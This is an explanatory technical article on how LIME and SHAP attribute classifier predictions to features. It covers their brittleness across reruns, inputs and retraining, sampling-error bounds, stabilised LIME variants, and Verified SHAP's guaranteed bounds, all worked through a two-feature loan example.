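# The brittleness of LIME and SHAP explanations of classifiers, and attempts to guarantee explanations formally

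## How LIME and SHAP explain a classifier's prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are widely used methods for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models. Given a trained classifier and one input, each method gives every input feature a number that estimates how much it contributed to the output. These numbers can be brittle, meaning they may change when someone reruns the method, alters the input slightly, or retrains the model. A model's owner can also make them misleading to hide what the model does. Researchers have responded with formal guarantees, which range from error bounds on the numbers to logical proofs that certain features are enough to determine a prediction.

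A supervised learning algorithm fits a function $f$ to examples with known labels, such as past loan applications marked "repaid" or "defaulted". The resulting classifier takes a new input $x$ with $d$ features and returns a score, often the probability of one class. Even with full access to the function, nobody can read a forest of a thousand decision trees and see why it turned down one applicant. A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to explain a prediction after training. LIME and SHAP produce a specific kind of post-hoc explanation called an attribution, which gives each feature a number that is positive if the feature raised the score and negative if it lowered the score. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, caution against reading attributions as causal effects. A large attribution for income describes how the classifier computes its score but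 does not show whether a pay rise would help the borrower repay.

In a toy example, a lender's classifier uses two features, income and payment record, each coded 1 for good and 0 for bad. It returns a score of 1 only if both are good, so $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$. An applicant with features $(1,1)$ therefore scores 1. How much of that score should we attribute to income?

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, answered this kind of question with a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the classifier near one input. Even if the classifier as a whole is very complicated, a short weighted sum of features might approximate it well enough there.

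LIME first represents the input in terms a person can follow. A text becomes a list of the words present, and a photograph becomes a list of superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. LIME marks each item with a 1 for "present", so the input becomes a string of ones, $x'$. It then makes perturbed samples by randomly choosing how many items to keep, then which ones, and switching the rest to zeros. It translates each string $z'$ back into a real input $z$ (the text with words deleted, or the photograph with patches greyed out), and the classifier scores it. This produces a table of altered inputs and their scores without access to the classifier's internals.

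Next come the weights. A sample that resembles the original should count for more than one that has lost nearly everything, so LIME gives each sample the weight

$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $D$ is a distance (cosine distance for text, ordinary Euclidean distance for images) and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. A small $\sigma$ confines attention to samples that barely differ from $x$; a large one lets distant samples count almost as much as close ones. The explanation is the surrogate $g$ that solves

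$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g).$$

The sum measures how poorly $g$ approximates the classifier on the weighted samples, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. For linear surrogates, Ribeiro and colleagues use $\Omega$ to limit $g$ to at most $K$ nonzero coefficients. An exact search over all sets of $K$ features would take too long, so the algorithm selects features with Lasso, a regression technique that shrinks weak coefficients to zero. It then fits the selected features by weighted least squares and uses the resulting coefficients as the attributions.

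In the loan example there are only four strings of ones and zeros, so no sampling is necessary. Let "absent" mean that a feature takes the value 0, let the squared distance be the number of features switched off, and fit a linear surrogate with an intercept to all four cases. Working through the least-squares algebra gives both features the same coefficient,

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\sigma^2}}.$$

With a very narrow kernel, each feature gets a coefficient close to 1, because the applicant loses the whole point if either feature alone is removed. With a very wide kernel, each gets 0.5, and at $\sigma=1$ each gets 0.73. These coefficients differ because they describe neighbourhoods of different sizes, chosen by the user or a software default. The classifier and the applicant are the same each time, and none of the coefficients is an error. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, count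 the difficulty of tuning the kernel width, especially with many features, among LIME's main weaknesses.

The original evidence that LIME works is decent, but narrower than its main result suggests. Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, limiting each prediction to at most ten features, so they knew which features each prediction used. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. However, the test did not check the size of the coefficients, and classifiers this sparse suit a sparse surrogate rather well.

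For a user study, LIME's developers deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after seeing LIME explanations, which highlighted the snow. The number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

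Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no selection of image patches can explain that label. And if the classifier is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear surrogate, so they suggested reporting how well the surrogate fits the samples it was trained on. They also expected the weighting to make the method fairly robust to sampling noise, but this expectation has held up less well.

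### SHAP

Users of LIME choose a kernel, a width and a penalty by rule of thumb. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) wanted to derive the attributions from stated principles instead, so they used cooperative game theory, which studies how players might divide what they earn together. They treated the features as the players and the prediction as the earnings.

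To divide the earnings one has to know what each subset of players could earn alone. This is the job of the value function $v(S)$, the classifier's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. Most classifiers will not run with features missing, so something must fill the gaps. In the common version, which Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, and Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, both set out, the known features keep the applicant's values and the others take values from reference data, usually a sample of the training set:

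$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

Lundberg and Lee start instead from the average output over cases that share the known values. They then assume that the features are independent, which reduces that average to this formula.

Suppose the lender's reference data contain the four possible applicants in equal numbers. One applicant in four scores 1, so $v(\varnothing)=0.25$ when nothing is known. If only the good income is known, the payment record is good half the time, so $v=0.5$. By symmetry, $v$ is also 0.5 if only the good payment record is known. If both are known, $v=1$.

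Income's contribution now depends on when it arrives. If income comes first, it lifts the expected score from 0.25 to 0.5, a contribution of 0.25. If it comes after the payment record, it lifts the score from 0.5 to 1. The Shapley value is the average over all orders, here $(0.25+0.5)/2=0.375$, and the payment record gets the same. For $d$ features the general formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

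where $D$ is the full set of features. The bracket is the marginal contribution of feature $i$ to the set $S$, and the fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ precede $i$ in a random order.

The two attributions sum to 0.75, which is the prediction of 1 minus the average prediction of 0.25. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy; other papers call it completeness. LIME does not guarantee it. In the loan example with a very wide kernel, the surrogate predicts 0.75 for the applicant, while the classifier outputs 1. Lundberg and Lee add two requirements. Missingness requires that a feature absent from the input get an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every set of other features, its attribution must not fall. They use earlier results from game theory to prove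 that only the Shapley values satisfy all three.

This theorem is the main reason for SHAP's prestige, but it is easy to read too much into it, because it holds only once someone has fixed the value function. Sarpong and Commey use the same product function at the same input. Each feature gets 0.5 against a single reference case of $(0,0)$, while moving the reference to $(1,0)$ gives the full point to the second feature, and both answers satisfy the axioms.

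Lundberg and Lee also compared their method with human judgement. They described a sickness score that is 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both and 0 with neither, and asked 30 people to divide up the score of a patient with both. The first symptom to be counted adds 5 and the second subtracts 3, so averaging over the two orders gives each symptom a Shapley value of 1. People's answers matched SHAP much better than LIME. This is evidence that Shapley values capture how people assign credit under a rule they already understand, but it doesn't show whether the values help someone who does not understand the rule.

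Exact Shapley values are hard to compute because the formula runs over every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each feature added. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact computation at about 20 features, unless the model has a structure to exploit, as tree ensembles do. Boetius and colleagues note that the problem is #P-hard for neural networks, which places it in a class that computer scientists regard as harder than the better-known NP-hard problems.

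KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version, gets around the formula by turning it into a regression, and this is where SHAP and LIME meet. It fits a linear surrogate to the value function:

$$\min_{\beta}\sum_{0<|S|<d}\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}\Bigl(\beta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i-v(S)\Bigr)^2,$$

subject to $\beta_0=v(\varnothing)$ and $\beta_0+\sum_i\beta_i=v(D)$. With these particular weights, the best coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. In the loan example only the two single-feature sets enter the sum, with equal weights, and the constraints fix the intercept at 0.25 and the sum of the coefficients at 0.75. The least-squares solution is 0.375 each, as before. Notice that the surrogate is still wrong in the middle: it predicts 0.625 for a good income alone, where the true value is 0.5. No additive formula can reproduce a rule that needs both features at once.

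LIME gives more weight to samples close to the original input, while KernelSHAP gives more weight to feature sets that are nearly empty or nearly full. With ten features, a set of one or nine features counts 70 times as much as a set of five. In practice KernelSHAP evaluates only a random sample of the sets, as LIME does with its perturbed samples, so its output also has sampling error.

### What "stable" can mean

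People who ask whether an explanation is stable may mean quite different things. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that different papers call the same property robustness, stability or even fidelity.

The simplest test is to run the method again on the same input and model. Any difference is run-to-run variation, which comes from random sampling. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, did this 50 times for each of 50 inputs from four tabular datasets. With a random forest as the classifier, SHAP returned the same numbers every time on two of the datasets, up to rounding, and its feature rankings were generally more repeatable than LIME's. An exact calculation, like the one for the loan applicant, has no such variation.

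Input sensitivity is how much an explanation changes between nearby inputs, such as two customers with almost the same file. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure it as the largest change in the attributions over all inputs within a given distance. High sensitivity can be appropriate, because an explanation should change when the classifier's behaviour does. If the loan applicant's payment record changes to bad, the score drops to 0, and the Shapley values move from 0.375 each to 0.125 for income and −0.375 for the payment record. Sensitivity is worrying when the explanation changes faster than the classifier it describes, which Subhash and colleagues point out can happen.

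Retraining raises a separate problem because it changes the function itself. Suppose nearly all past borrowers were good on both features or bad on both. A new model that uses only income would then be about as accurate as the old one, and SHAP with the same four reference cases would assign 0.5 to income and 0 to the payment record. Each explanation is correct for its own model. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes a check based on this idea for groups of models that perform almost equally well: if two models have different top features, each model's output should be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model's output is. Disagreement that passes this check reflects a real difference between the models rather than a defect in the explainer, though it may still be awkward for the lender.

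The last usage of "stable" applies to explanations that select a set of features instead of scoring them all. A selection is stable in this sense if the prediction made with all other features hidden does not change when more of them are revealed. If income is the selection for the loan applicant and hidden features are set to 0, the score is 0. Revealing the payment record raises the score to 1, so the selection is not stable in this sense, even if the method that chose it would choose it again on every run.

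None of this establishes that an explanation is faithful, meaning true of the classifier. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for keeping faithfulness separate from other desirable properties and treating it as a matter of degree. An explanation can be perfectly stable and still be unfaithful. For example, if the lender's file included the application's serial number as a third feature, which the classifier ignores, an "explainer" could return the same answer for every applicant and every model: serial number 0.75, income 0, payment record 0. This explanation would be perfectly repeatable, have zero input sensitivity and stay the same after retraining. Yeh and colleagues make the general point that a constant explanation has the lowest possible sensitivity but carries no information.

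Their measure of faithfulness exposes it at once. Infidelity compares the change in output that the attributions $\Phi$ predict with the change that actually happens when a perturbation $I$ alters the input:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\Phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

One test of infidelity uses three equally likely perturbations of the approved applicant: setting income to 0, setting the payment record to 0, or setting both to 0. Each lowers the classifier's output by 1. The constant explanation predicts no change in any of them, so its infidelity is 1, while the Shapley values score 0.28 (lower is better). Here too the choice of test matters, because a made-up attribution of two-thirds to each feature would score 0.11. The Shapley values average over four reference cases, whereas this test sets features to 0, so they do not minimize infidelity on it.

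Local accuracy is a weaker safeguard than its name suggests. The constant explanation happens to satisfy it for this applicant, because 0.75 is the right total, but fails for everyone the lender turns down. An explainer that always attributed the whole difference between the prediction and the average to the serial number would satisfy it for every applicant, yet its explanations would be meaningless.

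Stability and faithfulness need not conflict, but they are different quantities, and a study has to measure each. Yeh and colleagues found that moderate averaging of an explanation over a small neighbourhood of the input usually improved both. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) measures both for classifiers that flag attacks in network traffic. It measures stability as the overlap between the top features of repeated runs, and faithfulness as the correlation between the size of a feature's attribution and the change in score when the feature's average value replaces it. On two of the four datasets, standard LIME reached a perfect overlap of 1.0 with all three families of classifier. Yet in 5 of the 12 pairings of model and dataset, LIME's faithfulness correlation changed sign between the standard version and one adapted to network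 protocols.

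## Random sampling error, and guarantees on the computed scores

Run-to-run variation is the easiest form of brittleness to explain, because only the random numbers change between runs. In the loan example, income contributes 0.25 if it comes first and 0.5 if second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.375. Thirty features have more than $10^{32}$ possible orders, so software might draw some at random and average over those.

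Suppose we estimate income's score for the loan applicant the same way, by sampling random feature orders. Each order gives 0.25 or 0.5 with equal chance, so the standard deviation is 0.125 and the average over $m$ orders has a standard error of $0.125/\sqrt{m}$. With 100 orders, the standard error is 0.0125, and about 95% of runs give income a value between 0.35 and 0.40. Halving the error takes four times as many orders.

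An error this small hardly matters for the scores, but it can change the ranking. Income and the payment record have equal Shapley values, and in every order one of them gets 0.25 and the other 0.5. In a run of 100 orders, they tie only 8% of the time. In the other 92% of runs, one of them appears to be the most important feature. Two independent runs give different top features about 42% of the time. If a lender told applicants only the main reason for a decision, chance would determine which of the two features it gave.

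The software can remove much of this error by also using the reverse of each order it draws. Each pair then averages to exactly 0.375 for the loan applicant. Pairs also average to the exact score with any number of features, as long as the value function contains no interactions among three or more of them. With such interactions, some error remains.

The reference data can add a separate error. Suppose the software draws 100 new reference applicants for each run, from a population in which the four kinds are equally common. Even if it averages over all orders exactly, income's value has a standard error of about 0.041, more than three times the error from sampling 100 orders. Reusing one set of reference applicants makes the runs agree, but every run then has the same sampling error from that set.

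### Why LIME's coefficients move

LIME's coefficients change from sample to sample because LIME fits a straight line to a curved classifier, and the best line depends on which points were drawn. In ordinary statistics a regression line usually shifts because the measurements are noisy, but LIME's data have no noise. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) points out that every sampled point lies exactly on the classifier's surface, because the classifier supplied the score. If the classifier were linear wherever LIME samples, any reasonable sample would produce the same line, leaving aside LIME's penalty on large coefficients.

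The loan example has this misfit, since with a very wide kernel LIME's surrogate is wrong by 0.25 on each of the four possible cases. If LIME draws 100 cases at random instead of using all four once, the coefficient of 0.5 has a standard error of roughly 0.05.

Raza, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ITL-LIME*, measured how much this matters on real data. They trained a support vector machine and a neural network on each of four small datasets, two on diabetes in the Virgin Islands and Guam and two on depression among students in India. They then explained 40 inputs per dataset five times each and compared the top three features between runs. Their score is the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either, so identical lists score 1 and lists that differ in one feature score 0.5. Standard LIME's average score ranged from 0.79 to 0.92 across the eight pairings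 of dataset and classifier. If the lists never differed by more than one feature, an average of 0.79 would mean that one of the top three changed in over 40% of comparisons, and 0.92 that one changed in about one in six.

The amount of variation depends heavily on the classifier and the input. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on single inputs. For one document in a text classification task, LIME chose "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" every time. In another text task, different runs could select different words. They also trained a random forest to mimic COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and ran LIME 50 times on each of two high-risk records. LIME consistently chose the same five features, including race, age and the number of prior offences.

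Their most interesting test used artificial data with eight features. A decision tree divided the inputs into six regions, and a different set of three features determined the label in each. LIME's selections varied between runs. They were also systematically wrong in several regions, where LIME mostly picked the features that the tree used to separate the regions and missed the ones that determined the label locally. LIME's default samples spread about as widely as the training data, so many landed in other regions. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the spread by a factor of ten for an input in one of the regions where LIME had failed, LIME recovered the right three features for the random forest.

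### Kernel width and stability

Narrow neighbourhoods tend to make LIME less repeatable. Visani and colleagues demonstrated this with a one-dimensional curve. They varied the kernel width and recorded how well the line fitted the curve, using the standard $R^2$ measure, and how often repeated runs gave statistically equal slopes. As the kernel widened, the slopes became more repeatable but the fit got worse. Slopes are less repeatable with a narrow kernel because it gives real weight only to points that lie close together, and a line through such points can tilt a lot when one of them moves.

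This trade-off is common but not universal. In the loan example, a narrower kernel makes LIME slightly *more* repeatable. With 100 samples, the standard error is about 0.043 at $\sigma=1$, compared with 0.05 for a very wide kernel. A narrow kernel puts most of its weight on three cases (the applicant and the two cases with one feature switched off), and a linear surrogate can fit any three such cases perfectly, so the misfit shrinks and the scores vary less between samples.

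LIME's default settings can also produce a misleading sort of stability. The software fits the line by ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large coefficients. For a single feature and no intercept, the fitted slope is

$$\hat\beta=\frac{\sum_i w_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i x_i^2+\lambda},$$

where $w_i$ are the kernel weights and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty, 1 by default. If the kernel is so narrow that nearly all the weights are tiny, then $\lambda$ dominates the denominator and the slope goes to zero. It will go to zero on every run. Visani and colleagues argue that the penalty has no business there, since its purpose is to cope with noise and LIME's data have none.

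Their method, OptiLIME, lets the user choose a minimum fit and searches for the widest kernel that achieves it. They tried it on a model of death risk trained on a health survey of 14,407 people, with the minimum $R^2$ set to 0.9. An extra year of age added 3.56 points to the predicted risk of a 65-year-old and 0.79 to that of a 49-year-old. The search takes many LIME runs per explanation (60 evaluations in the one-dimensional example). It also picks a different kernel width for each person, so the two age coefficients describe neighbourhoods of different sizes and are harder to compare than they look.

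More sampling cannot fix a badly chosen kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg analysed LIME mathematically in 2020, and Amoukou and Brunel summarise two of their results. One is reassuring, since it shows that LIME's coefficients for a linear model are proportional to the model's partial derivatives. The other is that changing one of LIME's parameters can make the coefficient of an important feature vanish. Something like this might happen with a curved function. Suppose a score rises with age near the applicant's own age but falls with age over a wider range. A narrow kernel gives a positive slope and a wide one gives a negative slope, so at some width in between the slope is exactly zero, and more samples at that width would only bring LIME's estimate closer to zero.

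### Making LIME repeatable

Raza and colleagues compared standard LIME with six variants. The table shows how much the top three features overlap between repeated runs, and the surrogate's F1 score, which measures how well the surrogate reproduces the classifier's labels near the input (1 is perfect). Each range covers the eight pairings of dataset and classifier.

| Method | Main change | Overlap between runs | Surrogate F1 |
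|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | none | 0.79–0.92 | 0.56–0.81 |
| A-LIME | weights samples with a neural network | 0.86–0.99 | 0.63–0.84 |
| US-LIME | samples near the input and the decision boundary | 0.91–1 | 0.64–0.84 |
| S-LIME | adds samples until a statistical test is satisfied | 0.94–1 | 0.63–0.83 |
| BayLIME | combines samples with prior beliefs | 0.95–1 | 0.60–0.83 |
| D-LIME | uses real training examples from one cluster | 1 | 0.63–0.85 |
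| ITL-LIME | adds real examples from a related dataset | 1 | 0.66–0.90 |

The most direct way to remove random sampling error is to stop sampling. D-LIME (deterministic LIME) clusters the training data, finds the cluster closest to the input, and fits a linear model to its members. No step is random, so repeated runs give the same explanation. However, the explainer now needs the training data, and Visani and colleagues warn that the linear model may approximate the classifier badly where training examples are scarce.

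Raza and colleagues propose ITL-LIME, which tries to make up for scarce data by borrowing similar records from a larger dataset. They had 523 patient records from Guam, so to explain a prediction about a patient there, ITL-LIME adds similar patients from 96,738 mainland United States records. This requires a large dataset with the same features and labels, which many users won't have. ITL-LIME also trains a small neural network for each explanation to weight the borrowed records. Both this training and the clustering before it involve random choices, so the perfect overlap is an experimental result that the design does not guarantee.

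S-LIME keeps random sampling and uses a hypothesis test based on the central limit theorem to determine how many samples are enough. If the gap between two features halves, distinguishing them takes about four times as many samples, and each sample is another query to the classifier. For the loan applicant, whose two features tie, no number of samples would settle the order, so any practical version needs a cap on the number of samples.

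BayLIME brings in prior beliefs about the coefficients. In the simplest one-coefficient case, the Bayesian estimate is a weighted average,

$$\beta_{\text{post}}=\frac{\lambda_0\,\mu_0+\tau\,\hat\beta}{\lambda_0+\tau},$$

where $\mu_0$ is the prior guess, $\hat\beta$ is the estimate from the samples, and $\lambda_0$ and $\tau$ measure the confidence placed in each. If the two count equally, the run-to-run variation halves. But if the prior guess for income was zero, its coefficient also halves, from 0.5 to 0.25. With enough confidence in the prior, the explanation stops responding to the classifier at all. A good prior is worth having, for example one based on earlier explanations of similar cases, but the user then has to defend the prior as well as the explanation.

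US-LIME concentrates its samples on points near the input and near the classifier's decision boundary. A-LIME weights samples by distance, which it measures with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct the data. Both still sample at random, and A-LIME improved repeatability the least of the six. Raza and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder may learn poor distances when it has little training data.

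These comparisons come from the team that developed one of the methods compared. They use small datasets, and the overlap score ignores both the order of the top three features and the size of their coefficients. In the last two rows of the table, D-LIME and ITL-LIME both have an overlap of 1, so repeatability can't be used to choose between them, but ITL-LIME's surrogates agreed better with the classifier in every pairing.

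### How many samples SHAP needs

For Shapley values estimated from random orders, standard probability theory gives a guarantee that holds for every classifier. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far an average of independent draws can stray from its true mean. If each contribution lies in a range of width $R$, and the user wants all $d$ estimates to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true Shapley values with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to draw

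$$m\ \ge\ \frac{R^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

orders. A classifier's score lies between 0 and 1, so a contribution lies between −1 and 1, and $R=2$ is always safe.

For 20 features, an error of at most 0.01 and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 134,000 orders. Each order passes through 19 feature sets besides the empty and full ones, and with 100 reference rows each set takes 100 classifier queries, for a total of about 254 million. Enumerating all $2^{20}$ feature sets would take only about 105 million queries and give the exact answer. With 60 features, the guarantee takes about 920 million queries, but enumerating all $2^{60}$ sets is infeasible.

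The formula requires many sampled orders because it must hold even for the worst possible classifier. For income in the loan example, an error of 0.025 with 95% confidence takes about 100 orders under the usual normal approximation, but nearly 12,000 under Hoeffding's inequality with $R=2$. In practice, it makes sense to estimate the spread from the draws and report a standard error, which gives up some rigour but needs far fewer orders.

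This simple bound doesn't transfer directly to KernelSHAP, because KernelSHAP samples feature sets and fits a regression. LeverageSHAP, by Musco and Witter (2025), changes how the sets are sampled by using leverage, a statistical measure of how strongly a data point can influence a regression. Boetius and colleagues compared KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP with exact Shapley values for neural networks and found that LeverageSHAP had the lower error. A third estimator, TreeMSR, did well on some of the networks and badly on others. This unevenness was not obvious from its developers' tests on tree models with many features.

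Users often care more about the ranking of the features than about their scores, and a test on differences is more useful for this than separate error bars. For each sampled order, the test computes one feature's contribution minus the other's. It ranks one feature above the other only if the average difference is more than about two standard errors from zero. For the loan applicant with 100 orders, the average difference has to exceed 0.049. The test wrongly ranks one feature above the other in about 6% of runs, compared with 92% for simply sorting the scores.

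Confirming the order of the top five features takes several comparisons, and each one could be wrong by chance, so the threshold for each has to be stricter than for a single comparison. If the software repeats the test after every batch of samples and stops as soon as it succeeds, the procedure also has to correct for the repeated checks, because each is another chance for the test to succeed by luck.

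Conti and colleagues propose a different measure, which they call $k$-stability. They run an explainer many times and estimate the distribution of each feature's scores. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ they compute

$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p,q)}{\int\max(p,q)},$$

which is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top features that stay separated by more than a chosen threshold. With random forests, SHAP's $k$ was at least as large as LIME's for every input on two datasets, for 96% of inputs on a third and for 74% on the fourth.

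Converting the threshold into an error rate takes some work. Suppose the scores of two features are normally distributed with equal standard deviations, and their means are two standard deviations apart. Then $d$ is about 0.81, and if the scores are also independent, a single run ranks the features in the wrong order about 8% of the time. Extra runs do not bring $d$ closer to 1, because it describes the spread of scores from single runs. $d$ is therefore a good measure for someone who will run the explainer once, but less suitable for someone who can average 50 runs and wants to know which feature has the larger mean score.

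### When exact computation is possible

Sampling would be unnecessary if exact Shapley values could be computed quickly. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved in 2022 that computing them for neural networks is #P-hard. Problems in #P ask for the number of solutions. A standard example is counting how many of the $2^d$ possible assignments to $d$ yes-or-no variables make a logical formula true. A neural network can encode such a formula, returning 1 for true and 0 for false. If the reference data contain every assignment equally often, $v(\varnothing)$ is the fraction of assignments that make the formula true. By local accuracy, the Shapley values for an input $x$ add up to $f(x)-v(\varnothing)$. Anyone who could compute Shapley values quickly could therefore count the solutions quickly, by subtracting the sum of the values from $f(x)$ and multiplying the result by $2^d$.

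The same steps apply to the loan example. The Shapley values add up to 0.75 and the classifier's output is 1, so the difference is 0.25. Multiplying this by 4 gives 1, so the classifier approves exactly one kind of applicant.

SHAP usually works with a short list of reference rows, which makes $v(\varnothing)$ easy to compute, but the sum over feature sets still has exponentially many terms. Hardness results concern the worst case and, as Boetius and colleagues note, they do not rule out a fast calculation for a particular network.

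Decision trees do allow one, because a tree is a list of leaves, each reached by passing a few simple conditions. For a given leaf and reference row, let $A$ be the features on the path to the leaf for which only the applicant's value passes, and $B$ those for which only the reference value passes. Features for which both values pass make no difference, and if neither value passes for some feature, no mixture of the two rows can reach the leaf. Otherwise, a mixture reaches the leaf exactly when it takes all of $A$ from the applicant and all of $B$ from the reference row.

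A feature in $A$ therefore matters only if it arrives after the rest of $A$ and before all of $B$. With $a$ features in $A$ and $b$ in $B$, this happens in a fraction

$$\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}$$

of all orders, and the feature earns that fraction of the leaf's score. A feature in $B$ loses a similar fraction, with $a!\,(b-1)!$ on top. The software adds these amounts over all leaves and averages over the reference rows, and it never has to list the feature sets.

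For the loan classifier, only the "both good" leaf counts. Income scores 0.5 against a reference applicant with both features bad, 1 against one with only income bad, and 0 against each of the other two. The average is $(0.5+1+0+0)/4=0.375$, as before.

This shortcut depends on the value function that takes missing features from reference rows. Lundberg and Lee started from a different one, in which $v(S)$ is the average over real cases that share the known values. With that definition, knowing one feature changes the likely values of the others, so the leaf conditions no longer separate feature by feature and the simple formula fails.

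### Verified SHAP

Large groups of feature sets may behave almost alike in a neural network, even though it has no short list of leaves. Verified SHAP, the algorithm that Boetius and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses this similarity to calculate guaranteed lower and upper bounds on Shapley values. It relies on neural network verification, which covers techniques for proving what a network can and cannot output over a range of inputs. Other researchers have used these techniques to prove that certain features are enough to determine a prediction.

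To bound the Shapley value of feature $i$, the algorithm starts with all sets of the other features in one group. Later groups are defined by two lists: features that every set in the group must include, and features that every set must leave out. If the lists contain $r$ and $s-r$ features respectively, then the Shapley weights of all the sets in the group add up to

$$\Lambda=\frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}},$$

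so the algorithm knows how much a group counts without visiting its members.

It then bounds the marginal contribution of feature $i$ over the whole group. A mask of 1 means that a feature takes the applicant's value, and 0 means that it takes the reference value. For features on neither list, the algorithm lets the mask range over everything between 0 and 1 and pushes this range through the network layer by layer. If a layer computes $2a-b$, for example, and both $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1, the result lies between −1 and 2. Multiplying each group's bounds by its weight and adding up gives

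$$\sum_{\text{groups}}\Lambda\,\Delta^{\text{low}}\ \le\ \phi_i\ \le\ \sum_{\text{groups}}\Lambda\,\Delta^{\text{high}}.$$

If the gap is too wide, the algorithm picks the group that contributes most to it and splits that group on one more feature, which one half includes and the other leaves out.

A network with a single unit, $\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)$, can represent the loan classifier. It outputs 1 if both features are 1, and 0 otherwise. To bound income's Shapley value, the algorithm starts with one group, in which the payment record may be known or unknown. Simple interval arithmetic bounds income's marginal contribution between 0 and 0.75. These bounds are loose because they allow the payment record to change between known and unknown when income is added. Verified SHAP uses a sharper technique that tracks linear relationships between quantities, and here it would give 0.25 to 0.5. Splitting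 on whether the payment record is known produces two groups, each with weight one half, whose contributions are exactly 0.25 and 0.5. Their weighted average is 0.375, which is now both the lower and upper bound on income's Shapley value.

The splitting eventually isolates every feature set, so the bounds always reach the exact value given enough time. For a linear model, the bounds meet at the first step. For other networks, the time depends on how soon the groups become small enough for the network to be nearly linear within each one.

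Boetius and colleagues tested the method on ten inputs from each of about a dozen tabular datasets, with 100 reference rows and a ten-minute limit. They compared it with ExactSHAP, the enumeration routine in the standard SHAP software. In the table, "within 10%" means that every Shapley value differs from the midpoint of its interval by at most 10% of the network's output. Times are medians in seconds, and a dash means the method ran out of time or memory.

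| Dataset | Feature sets | ExactSHAP | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | $2^{16}$ | 4 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| German | $2^{20}$ | 9 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Mushroom | $2^{22}$ | – | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| Default | $2^{23}$ | – | 127 | 132 | 133 |
| Auto | $2^{25}$ | – | 81 | 213 | 316 |
| Steel | $2^{27}$ | – | 37 | 322 | – |
| Breast cancer | $2^{30}$ | – | 49 | 322 | – |
| Annealing | $2^{38}$ | – | 269 | – | – |
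| Sonar | $2^{60}$ | – | 13 | – | – |

Enumeration was faster than Verified SHAP up to $2^{20}$ feature sets, but ran out of GPU memory beyond that. Verified SHAP found exact values for up to $2^{25}$ sets, about 33 million, on Auto, a network that predicts a quantity. The largest tabular classifier for which it found exact values was Default, with $2^{23}$ sets.

The 10% margin for sonar in the table is wide for a network with 60 features. The attributions add up to the network's output minus its average output. If the average is small and the features share the total evenly, each would get less than 2% of the output, and an interval of plus or minus 10% could not establish whether an attribution is positive or negative. The bounds can still identify a few dominant features. On one sonar input, a separate run had narrowed the margin to 1.13% when it reached its 400-second limit.

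The method failed to reach tight bounds on three other datasets: hepatitis C (28 features), lung cancer (56) and online news (58). Network size does not explain this, since the lung cancer network has two hidden layers of four units each, far smaller than the sonar network's two layers of 32. The irregularity of the learned function may matter more. The hepatitis network was right on only 25% of test cases with four classes, so it may have learned little besides noise, but Boetius and colleagues did not establish the cause. They did find that the width of the first bounds strongly predicts how much splitting will follow, so a user can tell early that a case is hopeless.

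Computation time also depends on the type of unit in the network. For the mushroom data, exact values took 25 seconds for a network with one hidden layer of eight of the usual piecewise-linear units, and 670 seconds for one with smooth tanh units. Widening the first network's hidden layer increased the time only in proportion to the number of parameters, probably because the larger networks had learned much the same rule.

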